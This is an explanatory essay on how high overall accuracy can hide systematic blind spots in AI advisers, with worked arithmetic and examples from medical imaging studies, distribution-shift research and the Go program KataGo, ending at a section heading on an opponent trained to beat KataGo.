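# Blind Spots of AI Decision Advisers: How High Overall Accuracy Hides Systematic Weakness

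## What a blind spot is and how an average hides it

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output a person uses to make a decision, such as a program that flags tumours on scans, a Go program that recommends a move, or a language model that answers a question about a tenancy contract. Developers usually sum up how good such a system is in one number, its overall accuracy, which is the share of test cases it gets right, with every case counted equally. An adviser can score higher on this measure than the people it advises and still have a blind spot, which is one kind of case that it repeatedly gets wrong.

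Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which works towards a diagnosis step by step, is a current example of an adviser that beats people overall. The journal *Science* published the company's study of it on 22 October 2026. The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

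The test imitates a consultation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up in an earlier version of the study. A doctor or an AI system starts from two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies only the findings requested. Another language model grades the diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or a 5 counts as correct. MAI-DxO is a language model instructed to play a panel of five doctors. One, for instance, keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another argues against the disease at the top. In that 2025 version, MAI-DxO scored 80%, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration, while the physicians scored 20%.

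The comparison is limited because Microsoft tested the system against individual doctors rather than teams of specialists, and a simulation cannot show whether patients would fare better. Even if the 83% is accurate, the system failed on about 52 of the 304 cases, and nobody can tell which ones from the score alone. The failures may have nothing in common, or they may include nearly every case in which, for example, a drug's side effect looks like an infection. The score would be 83% either way, but a doctor with a patient on that drug would want to know which is true.

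Overall accuracy also hides how serious the errors are, because it counts each one as a single wrong answer. On the grading scale that Nori and colleagues used, wrong answers include both a 3, for a diagnosis in the right general category with an error that would change the tests or the prognosis, and a 1, for a diagnosis that would probably lead to harmful care.

### Slices and the weighted average

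A slice is a subset of cases that share a describable property, such as "emergencies without textbook signs" or "patients over eighty". MAI-DxO failed 52 of the 304 cases, but "cases the system fails" is not a useful description of them, because nobody can check whether the next patient fits it before the correct answer is known.

Suppose someone divides all the test cases into slices that do not overlap and that together cover everything. Write w for a slice's share of the cases and a for the system's accuracy on that slice. Overall accuracy A is then the sum, over all the slices, of share times accuracy:

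A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The shares add up to 1, so A is a weighted average, and a slice with a small share barely moves it. If a system is right in 94% of cases, its errors could all fall in one slice, so any slice with 6% of the cases or less could have an accuracy of zero. A larger slice with share w must have an accuracy of at least 1 − (1 − A)/w. At 94% overall, that minimum is 40% for a slice with a tenth of the cases and 88% for a slice with half of them. A high average is therefore evidence about the bulk of the cases but not about a small enough slice. MAI-DxO's accuracy on the journal cases was 83%, so it could have been wrong on every case in a slice containing up to 17% of them.

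Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, imagine a trial in which doctors and an AI system each detect 95% of cancers. Most of these cancers are fairly benign, and a short delay in treatment does no harm. But 5% belong to a rare, aggressive subtype for which any delay drastically shortens the patient's life. Doctors put disproportionate effort into learning to spot that subtype. An AI system trained to detect "cancer" as a single category is not trained to give the subtype extra weight, and it has seen few examples of it. They think the doctors might well catch most of the aggressive cases while the system misses most of them, and the trial's main result would not show the difference. A system that missed every aggressive cancer but caught all the others would still score 95%.

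Their example is hypothetical, but it illustrates failures they measured in real imaging systems. They trace those failures to hidden stratification, which occurs when one labelled class contains distinct unlabelled subclasses. This arises from how people prepare training data.

A blind spot is a slice on which a system consistently errs far more often than its overall accuracy suggests. There is no agreed figure for "far more often", and how large a gap deserves attention depends on how serious the errors' consequences are, as the worked example below shows.

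### Errors that are easy to confuse with a blind spot

Every adviser makes some unrelated errors. If an adviser that is right in 94% of cases made its errors at random, a slice of 300 cases would contain about 18 errors. If the slice contains 210, chance does not explain them. Chance is much harder to rule out in small tests. A slice that makes up 3% of Microsoft's 304 journal cases has nine cases, and anyone who reads a few dozen failures afterwards will find some description that happens to fit several of them. This is why the definition includes "repeatedly". Someone has to write the description down first, and the failures have to occur again in fresh cases that fit it.

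A blind spot is different from an "unknown unknown", the term researchers use for a case that a system gets wrong while reporting high confidence. A single scan misread with a reported confidence of 99% is an unknown unknown, even if it belongs to no pattern of errors. An adviser that reports low confidence on every case in its weak slice has a blind spot with hardly any unknown unknowns, and the low confidence gives a careful user some warning. The user is worst off when the weak slice is full of confident errors.

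Some slices are hard for everyone. Sometimes two diseases have the same early signs, and no one could tell them apart on the first day. An adviser's accuracy will drop on such cases, and the slice may count as a blind spot under the definition above, which compares the system only with its own average. But the person deciding whether to follow the advice needs to know whether the adviser is less accurate than they are on these cases. An adviser can fall below its own average on a slice and still be more accurate than the person, or match its average and still be less accurate. The figures in the table are invented, and the adviser's overall accuracy is 94%.

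| Slice | Adviser right | Person right | Adviser below its own average? | Adviser below the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases only the adviser finds hard | 30% | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| Cases everyone finds hard | 30% | 25% | Yes | No |
| Cases in the person's own specialty | 94% | 99% | No | Yes |

On cases that everyone finds hard, the person should still take the advice, even though it is poor, or preferably look for more information. On cases in the person's own specialty, the adviser is exactly as accurate as its overall score suggests, but the person should still overrule it when they disagree and have no other evidence. The dangerous cases are those that are hard only for the adviser, because the person has good reason to trust it in general but would have done better alone. A person's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where these cases are, because the boundary between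 what AI systems do well and what they do badly does not follow what people find hard. Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier.

Microsoft's two sets of cases show, on a modest scale, how much the second comparison can vary. The physicians scored 36% on the journal cases and 47% on the emergency cases, while the system scored 83% and 80%, so its lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33. The sets come from different sources, and the system's three-point drop is too small to read much into. Its lead shrank mainly because the physicians found the emergency cases a good deal easier.

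### A worked example

Suppose an adviser is right in 94% of cases and a person is right in 90%. On one slice, which makes up 3% of the cases, the adviser is right only 30% of the time, while the person is right 85% of the time. Should the person follow the adviser?

Of 10,000 cases, 300 are in the slice. The adviser gets 70% of those wrong, which makes 210 errors, and the person gets 15% wrong, which makes 45. Over all 10,000 cases, the adviser makes 600 errors and the person makes 1,000. In the 9,700 cases outside the slice, then, the adviser makes 390 errors and the person makes 955.

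| | Cases | Adviser's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the slice | 300 | 210 | 45 |
| Everywhere else | 9,700 | 390 | 955 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 1,000 |

Outside the slice, the adviser is right in about 96.0% of cases and the person in about 90.2%. Weighting the adviser's accuracy outside and inside the slice by the share of cases in each gives its overall accuracy: 0.97 × 96.0% + 0.03 × 30% ≈ 94%. The slice contains 3% of the cases but more than a third of the adviser's errors (210 of 600).

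If all errors cost the same, the adviser is plainly better, with 600 errors to the person's 1,000. Now let an error in the slice cost c times as much as an ordinary one. The total cost of following the adviser, in units of one ordinary error, is 390 + 210c. The cost of relying on the person is 955 + 45c. The two are equal when

390 + 210c = 955 + 45c

165c = 565

c ≈ 3.4

The adviser is the better choice below that ratio, and the person is the better choice above it. At c = 3 the totals are 1,020 for the adviser and 1,090 for the person; at c = 4 they are 1,230 and 1,135. The ratio is the person's extra errors outside the slice (565) divided by the adviser's extra errors inside it (165).

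A ratio of 3.4 is not large. In Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon's cancer scenario, the ratio would be many times higher, because an ordinary miss causes a harmless delay while a miss in the rare subtype may shorten the patient's life by years. Yet every report that gives only overall accuracy can show the adviser as four percentage points better than the person.

### The case for judging by averages

The average is still a reasonable measure, because people have blind spots too. The person in the example makes 955 errors outside the slice, and there is no reason to suppose they are spread evenly. Some may well fall in a slice of the person's own, such as a disease they have never seen or a kind of patient they tend not to believe, and the adviser may do well there. Someone who rejects the adviser because of its one known weakness avoids 165 errors but takes on 565 others, which are just as real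 even though they haven't been traced to a known weakness.

If every error does the same harm, it is right to judge an adviser by its average. The total harm is then the number of errors times the harm of one error, and the number of errors depends only on overall accuracy. How the errors are spread over the slices does not affect the total. It would also be unfair to judge the adviser by its worst slice and the person by their average. Any system will look bad on some slice if the slices are fine enough, and Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon acknowledge that "there are subsets all the way down". A weak slice is therefore not enough reason on its own to turn an adviser down.

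The argument assumes not only that all errors are equally serious but also that the test has the same mix of cases as actual use, because the formula uses each slice's share of the test. In the worked example, if the accuracies stay the same but the slice grows beyond about 9.6% of cases, the person makes fewer errors than the adviser, even when all errors are equally serious. A clinic could easily pass that point if it happens to attract more patients of the kind the adviser handles badly. Nori and colleagues took most of MAI-DxO's test cases from consecutive entries in a journal series of diagnostic challenges, with answers that range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormonally active tumour. This is a good way to make a hard test, but it gives little indication of how common each kind of case is in a waiting room. The emergency cases should be closer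 to that mix. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers drew them from a major database of emergency-room admissions, and that they will next test the system on triage in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital.

The average is also the right criterion only for a choice between always following the adviser and never following it. A person who knew about the slice and could recognise cases in it could instead follow the adviser on the other 9,700 cases and use their own judgement on the 300. That makes 390 + 45 = 435 errors, or an accuracy of about 95.7%, which is better than either the adviser or the person alone, and it remains better at any cost ratio. This is the practical reason to look for blind spots in an adviser that is already good, though finding one is usually not a reason to stop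 using the adviser.

Averages also hide who is affected by the errors, which matters even when every error is equally serious. If the slice is a group of patients, a hospital that switches from the person to the adviser lowers everyone else's risk of a wrong answer from about 10% to 4% but raises that group's risk from 15% to 70%. The total number of errors falls by 400. Whether that trade is acceptable is a moral question, and it only comes up if someone has looked at the slice separately.

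### Advice on important decisions

Forethought's *AI for decision advice* is about decisions where bad advice could do serious damage, unlike the small matters that much AI advice is about. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go, expects people to ask AI for advice more often as the systems improve. If AI also speeds up technological change, people may need its advice just to understand what is going on. Those who rely on it most may then be the most successful and may end up with outsized influence, so a good deal could depend on what the systems advise in a fairly small number of conversations.

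The argument is a forecast, and every step in it is conditional. In the terms of the worked example, though, important decisions are a tiny share of everything people ask, so an adviser's performance on them barely affects its overall accuracy, yet an error in one of them can do far more than 3.4 times the harm of an ordinary error.

Forethought also offers some evidence that advisers may be weak in just this area. The article's author invented scenarios in which someone asks an AI system for advice on a weighty decision, wrote the answer a good adviser would give, and compared it with the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In high-stakes cases, the author often wanted the system to point out how much was at stake and to ask whether the person was approaching the decision in the right way, or should first involve more people or gather more information, for example. The systems often went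 straight into a detailed analysis of the question as put, even when they had too little context for a helpful one. This is one author's judgement of invented scenarios and gives no error rate, so it cannot establish a blind spot in the sense defined here. It does suggest a weakness to look for, which a test with fixed questions and one right answer each would probably miss because an adviser gets no credit for asking whether the question was the right one.

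## How training data and shortcuts create weak spots

Most blind spots originate in training, the process that sets a model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output). A developer collects examples with known answers, such as X-rays that doctors have labelled "fracture" or "no fracture". A program then adjusts the parameters in small steps so that the model's outputs fit the labels better. The program reduces the average error over all the examples, and a small slice barely affects that average, just as it barely affects overall accuracy.

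### What training minimises

For each example, the program computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If that probability is 99%, the loss is 0.01. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. Divide the training examples into slices with shares w₁ to wₙ, and write L₁ to Lₙ for the average loss on each slice. The program then tries to minimise

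L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

This is the formula for overall accuracy with losses in place of accuracies. At each training step, the program makes the small change to the parameters that lowers L fastest. Suppose a slice has 1% of the examples, and a change would raise the loss by 0.9 on each of them and lower it by 0.01 on every other example. The slice would add 0.009 to the average loss and the other examples would subtract 0.0099, so the average would fall. The change would count as an improvement, even though it harms each example in the slice ninety times as much as it helps any other example.

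Rare and common cases don't always compete like this, because a large network often has enough parameters to fit every training example. But if the data contain only a dozen images of a rare tumour, the network can fit these by memorising them, including details that no other patient's scan will share. Its loss on this tumour is then close to zero in training but high in use.

Coarse labels add to the problem. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "lung cancer", a label that covers solid and partly solid tumours, some in the middle of the chest and some near its edges. The loss compares the model's output with that one label, whichever type of tumour the image shows. The developer cannot calculate the loss for each type separately without knowing which images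 show that type.

Models can also learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but are not what the task is about. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, a 2026 study of photographs of the retina, contains an unusually plain example. The researchers pooled several image collections and trained models to sort the photographs into seven categories, including diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Every photograph of diabetic retinopathy came from a collection whose images were 1,024 pixels wide, while the collections for the other six categories had images 512 pixels wide. When the researchers audited the pooled data, they found that image width alone correctly showed whether a photograph was labeled diabetic retinopathy for 11,221 of 11,223 images. Networks usually receive images resized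 to one format, so the models may not have had access to the width itself. But collections also tend to differ in their cameras, sharpness and compression, and a model could have used any of those differences instead. The researchers rebuilt the data set and reported the results from both versions side by side.

A shortcut can also keep a model from learning the features the task is meant to depend on. Once the model uses a shortcut to assign 99% probability to an example's correct label, that example has a loss of only about 0.01 and almost no further influence on the parameters. If most X-rays of a disease also show a telltale piece of hospital equipment, a model that recognises the equipment can barely reduce its loss on those images by learning the signs of the disease. Only the images without the equipment still have a high loss, and there may be too few of them for the model to learn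 those signs.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical images with incomplete records, describes GroupDRO, the standard alternative to minimising average loss. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst-off group, but someone has to define the groups first, and the groups that matter clinically often don't match the information developers have about their images. Other methods need fewer group labels. One gives extra weight to the examples that an ordinary model got wrong.

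### Hidden stratification in X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon's imagined cancer trial originated in the 2019 paper, which introduced the term "hidden stratification" and was formally published in 2020. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed three ways to measure the effect. These require new labels for the test images at most, and none for the much larger training set.

In schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses in advance and labels every test image accordingly. The model's performance can then be measured on each listed subclass, but not on any the expert forgot. In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. This takes less labelling and can reveal a subclass nobody had thought of, but it relies on the expert noticing a pattern, and a rare subclass may produce too few errors for one to be visible. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar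 images and flags groups with many errors. Researchers have since developed this approach much further, as in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026).

The researchers expected a model to do worse on a subclass that is rare, is often mislabeled, has subtle visual signs, or lacks a shortcut. They examined three sets of X-rays. For the hip fracture set, they measured sensitivity, the share of fractures that the model flagged. For the other two, they used the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

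| X-rays | Measure | All cases | Subclass | Result on the subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | Sensitivity | 0.981 | Fractures of the neck of the thigh bone | 0.911 |
| | | | Subtle fractures | 0.900 |
| Abnormal bones and joints | AUC | 0.91 | Metal hardware | 0.98 |
| | | | Degenerative joint disease | 0.76 |
| Collapsed lungs | AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| | | | Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

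Two of the paper's four authors had worked with others to develop the hip-fracture model on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model performed very well overall, with an AUC of 0.994, and missed about 12 of 643 fractures. About seven of these were in the neck of the thigh bone, although such fractures made up only 13% of the total. The gap is statistically significant, but the model's 91% sensitivity for these fractures would be respectable in many settings. Whether it amounts to a blind spot depends on how harmful it is to miss such a fracture and send the patient home.

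In the images of bones and joints, the model did worst on the largest subclass, degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal cases. It did far better on metal hardware such as screws and plates, which made up only 11%, so rarity can't explain the weakness. The labels are a more likely cause. A radiologist who reviewed the images found that the original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. A model trained on such labels partly learns to call worn joints normal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave unimportant findings out of their reports. They think this particular weakness would do little harm to patients, because worn joints are seldom an urgent or unexpected finding.

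The study of collapsed lungs used images from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its model was a copy of a well-known chest X-ray classifier and detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87, closely matching the published result. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain, and 80% did.

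A doctor needs advice on a chest X-ray before treatment. A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is usually out of danger, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. Four fifths of the cases behind the model's score had a drain, so advice on them would have come too late to matter. On the remaining fifth, the AUC was 0.77. When the model flagged a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time on images with a drain and 60% of the time on images without one.

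The comparison leaves some doubt about the cause of the gap. Doctors often leave a small lung collapse to heal without a drain, and small collapses are harder to see, so even a model that ignored drains would probably do somewhat worse on untreated patients. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to add or remove the drain in the images without changing the disease. The distinction matters less to people using the model, because the model does badly on untreated patients either way.

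### Jaw tumours and the rare class

The subclass in the lung images was hidden because it had no label, but a classifier can do just as badly on a labelled class that is rare. Yesil (2026), in *AI Failed to Detect Jaw Tumors in Radiographs*, reports on a *BMC Oral Health* study that trained a classifier to tell abscesses, cysts and tumours apart on dental X-rays of the whole jaw, using pathologists' reports as the correct answers. The classifier was right on 96.4% of its training images and 71.1% of 90 new ones. In the new images, it recognised 87.5% of the abscesses, 72.5% of the cysts and none of the tumours.

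These percentages fit a test set of 40 abscesses, 40 cysts and 10 tumours. The classifier would then have been right on 35 abscesses and 29 cysts, or 64 of 90 cases (71.1%). If it had classified every abscess and cyst correctly, it would have scored 88.9% without recognising a single tumour. The study also reported a balanced accuracy of 53.3%, the mean of 87.5%, 72.5% and zero, which gives each class the same weight whatever its size. This lower figure indicates a problem, but only the separate figures show that the classifier fails on tumours.

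With only ten cases, the classifier's true recognition rate for tumours may be above zero, since a classifier that recognised 26% of them would still miss ten in a row about one time in twenty. But the true rate is very unlikely to be near the rate for cysts. The study also included a second model, which marks where a lesion is. It located 60% of the tumours and named 30% of them correctly, so an adviser that combined the two models would have drawn attention to some of the tumours, even if it often misnamed them.

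Yesil blames the shortage of tumour images, which is a plausible cause of the classifier's failure. Yesil also argues that the data must be at fault when two quite different networks fail on the same class. But the second model was hardly worse at naming tumours than cysts (30% against 32.5%) and was much better at locating tumours, so the two networks did not really fail on the same class.

*Deep Learning-Assisted Localization of Cystic Lesions and Benign Tumors* shows that rarity does not fully explain missed jaw lesions in general. The study tested a network on 47 lesions of four types from a hospital in Taichung. The network located 55.3% of them overall, but that figure does not describe any of the four types well. It located 93.3% of one type, a cyst that forms around the crown of an unerupted tooth, and between 36.8% and 40.0% of each of the other three. The percentages imply that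 the most common type in the test, with 19 lesions, had the lowest location rate.

### Machines that leave fingerprints

The researchers in the chest-drain study could not control how strong the shortcut was, but Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) could in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. A computer can use this ultrasound to map blood and its oxygen content. The researchers used calf images from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, which restricts blood flow to the legs. The images came from two machines of the same make and model.

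The two machines left different marks on their images. One produced ring-shaped noise, as well as streaks from broken sensors. On the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The researchers applied corrections that reduced these flaws but did not eliminate them, and then trained a model to tell which machine had taken an image. It did so perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. On patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the AUC was still 0.98 when the model had several wavelengths of light, but fell to 0.74 when it had only one.

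Next the researchers trained models to detect the disease. In the original data, each machine had imaged roughly as many patients as healthy people, so knowing the machine did not help predict the disease. The researchers then selected subsets of the data in which machine and disease had a chosen correlation between −1 and 1. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, a correlation of strength 0.5 means that one machine imaged three quarters of the patients and one quarter of the healthy people. A model that only recognised the machine would then have an AUC of 0.75. Detecting the disease from the tissue itself was hard, and models reached an AUC of about 0.77. The shortcut therefore predicted the disease almost as well as the real signs did, and it was far easier to learn.

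The model trained on data with a correlation of this strength did well on test images with the same or a stronger link between machine and disease. As the link weakened and then reversed, its performance fell steadily. It tended to label images from one machine as diseased and images from the other as healthy. A model trained on balanced data performed about equally well on every test. The bias was already noticeable at a correlation of 0.25, where one machine imaged 62.5% of the patients and 37.5% of the healthy people. At a correlation of 1, the models relied entirely on which machine took the image, and the parts of the image that most influenced their output included the area above the skin, where there is no tissue to diagnose.

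Bender and colleagues built the correlation into the training data, so the experiment shows what such models do when a shortcut exists, but not how often one exists in practice. A correlation of 0.25 could easily arise by accident, however, for instance if a specialist clinic owns one machine and a screening centre the other. The two machines were also different versions, so two identical ones might be harder to tell apart. Balancing the data removed the bias, but it meant discarding images from an already small set. Balancing also requires someone to have suspected the machine beforehand.

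### Accuracy on the line

If the test images come from the same two clinics as the training images, the photoacoustic model that relies on traces of the machine in the image will score well, perhaps better than one that relies on the tissue. Someone choosing between them by accuracy could pick the wrong one. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice, and for some years the evidence suggested that it was rare.

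*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on data from the same source as their training data (in-distribution) with their accuracy on data from another source (out-of-distribution). For example, a model trained on X-rays from one hospital might be used on those from another. Nearly all models did worse on the new source, but those that did better on the familiar source also did better on the new one. On a graph with one point per model, the points lay close to a rising straight line.

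The exact definition uses a transformation Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Accuracy is on the line if there is a constant a and a small tolerance ε such that, for every model f,

|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

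If a is positive, the line rises, and the model that is more accurate on familiar data is also more accurate on other data. Many researchers took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice, because a model that relies on one should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on other data.

Later work found exceptions. Teney and colleagues reported in 2023 that with a more varied selection of models, some real data sets show other patterns, including a falling line. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains one way the line can reverse. When some training labels are wrong, a network that fits all its training examples has to fit the wrong labels too. It does this by using nuisance features, which are details unrelated to the answer. These details have little effect on the output for familiar data, so accuracy stays high there, but they differ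 in data from a new source, and the network's dependence on them then causes errors. More training data doesn't necessarily help, because it brings more wrong labels to fit.

Even where the line rises, it describes an average over all the new data. In an invented example, two models detect collapsed lungs, and one of them relies heavily on chest drains. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 80% of the collapsed lungs have a drain, compared with 70% at a new hospital.

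| | Model that relies on drains | Model that relies on the lung |
|---|---|---|
| Detects, with a drain | 98% | 85% |
| Detects, without a drain | 50% | 70% |
| Detects overall, first hospital | 88.4% | 82.0% |
| Detects overall, new hospital | 83.6% | 80.5% |

The model that relies on drains performs better overall in both hospitals, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line", but it performs much worse for patients without a drain. The other model would do better overall only in a hospital where fewer than about 61% of the collapsed lungs have a drain. Anyone who compares only the overall figures from these two hospitals will conclude that the shortcut does no harm.

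### A search for the reversal

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden reversals in data sets where models that are more accurate on data like their training data also tend to be more accurate on new data. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the new data on which those models are less accurate than the others.

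The researchers train hundreds or thousands of models on the same training data, varying the type of network, its starting point and its settings. They measure each model's in-distribution accuracy, then run every model on every example from the new source and record the results in a table, with a one for each right answer and a zero for each wrong one. From this table they can compute each model's accuracy on any subset of the examples, and how that accuracy correlates with in-distribution accuracy across all the models. They aim to choose S examples that make this correlation as low as possible.

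There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 in place of a yes or a no, and adjusts the weights in small steps, much as training adjusts parameters, to minimise

corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

The second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S. The procedure may not find the best subset, so there could be a larger reversal than the one it finds.

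The researchers applied it to six data sets, using between 710 and 4,200 models for each. For one of the data sets, they used two different hospitals as the new source. They counted a subset as a reversal if the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Task | New source | Examples from the new source | Largest subset with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any finding or none | Another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
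| Online comments: toxic or not | Comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides: tumour or not | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Tissue slides: tumour or not | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Everyday objects | Another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wild animals | Cameras at another location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in different styles | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

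For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new images but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. For the wild animals, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 photographs. Smaller subsets generally allow a more negative correlation, in some cases as low as about −0.9.

The researchers claim more than the numbers in the table support when they say that the best model on average could be the worst model for 6 to 75% of the new data (the paper rounds the figure for chest X-rays down). A correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency for better models to do worse, so the best model could still rank in the middle on that subset. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences. If accuracy falls on 77% of the images as models improve but rises overall, it must rise on the other 23% more than three times as fast as it falls on the 77%. It can rise only so fast, so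 the losses on such a large subset are probably modest. Still, the subsets are large enough to show that accuracy on familiar data can be a poor basis for choosing a model for most of the cases in a new place.

It's harder to say what the cases in a subset have in common. The selected wildlife photographs tended to show animals that were partly hidden or caught at night by an infrared camera, while the rest looked more like the training data, with the animal in the centre and in daylight. The selected chest X-rays differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how many showed medical devices or a condition of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. These differences were not large. For instance, the rate of one group of pleural conditions was 68% in the subset and 61% overall. The researchers also asked language and vision models to describe the subsets, without consistent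 success. One description of a collection of everyday photographs was "x-ray or radiographic". Without a usable description, such a subset is not yet a blind spot. A reversal also doesn't require low accuracy. On the tissue slides, every model did better than chance even within the selected subset.

### Whether any search would find one

A sceptic will suspect that, with so many subsets to choose from, a search can always find one on which the weaker models beat the stronger ones. Even if every model's errors were random, the search could collect the images that the weaker models happened to get right and the stronger ones happened to get wrong.

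Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by using one group of models to select the images and a separate group to measure the correlation. If the reversal had come from luck, it should have disappeared in the second group, because new models would not repeat the first group's lucky guesses, but it persisted. This is the best answer to sceptics, and the other checks mostly deal with more specific doubts.

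Models of the same type may be so alike that a new group of them isn't really new, so the researchers repeated the test with entirely different types of network in the two groups. For the chest X-rays, the reversal weakened but remained. In case a few extreme models were responsible, they also replaced the usual correlation with one based only on the models' ranks, and the results were similar. When they ran the search separately for subsets of different sizes, it chose many of the same images, more than random selection would.

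The researchers also compared the results with simpler ways of choosing images. Random subsets showed the same positive correlation as the full data. On the images that the models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so the search had found something other than the hardest cases. The images that a separate vision model judged least like the training data usually showed a positive correlation. The search was less successful on the sketches, where it found a negative correlation only in small subsets. When the subset reached 60% of the sketches, the correlation was about zero.

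These checks show that the reversal isn't a fluke of the particular models, but not whether it extends beyond the selected images. OODSelect picks individual images, and the researchers measured the reversal on those same images. A stricter test would require a good description of the subset in words, so that researchers could collect new images that fit it and see whether the reversal returns.

Wrong labels in the new data could also account for some of the effect. The labels for this set of chest X-rays came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and such software makes mistakes. If an X-ray shows a clear abnormality but is labeled "no finding", a good model will report the abnormality and be marked wrong, while a poor model may overlook it and be marked right. Every such image contributes to a reversal, including for new models and other types of network. If wrong labels were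 the main cause, they should be common among the images that models most often get wrong and produce a clear reversal there, but the researchers did not find one. That counts against the explanation without ruling it out, since accuracy on those images may be too low for all models to show much of a trend.

The reversal also did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text and can classify images without training for the particular task. Their accuracy on the selected subsets rose with their accuracy on the original data, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn that this does not show the models are free of shortcuts. The models had not been trained specifically on either source, so both may have been equally new to them. Alternatively, since many of the data sets are public, both may have been part of their training data.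 The subsets reveal weaknesses that come from one particular set of training data, so finding the weaknesses of a model trained differently would require a separate search.

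## Situations missing from an agent's training: Go programs and simulators

An image classifier learns from examples that people have collected, but a game-playing agent (an AI system that chooses one action after another) usually produces its own examples by practising. If a kind of situation never comes up while the agent practises, the training loss does not depend on what the agent would do there. The agent can then be far better than any human in situations it has practised and still fail in one that a beginner would handle.

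The best-studied example comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, released by the programmer David Wu in 2019, is the strongest Go program available to download. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin lost the first game heavily. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that in the second game he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He won by 4.5 points. The Korean journalist 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin also won the third game, taking the match 2–1.

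Given a position, KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search then improves on both by trying possible continuations. The program plays against itself using this search, then trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and who won. Because both sides are the same strong player, positions that such a player avoids rarely appear in the training data. The network's output for them is a guess based on more ordinary positions.

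### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

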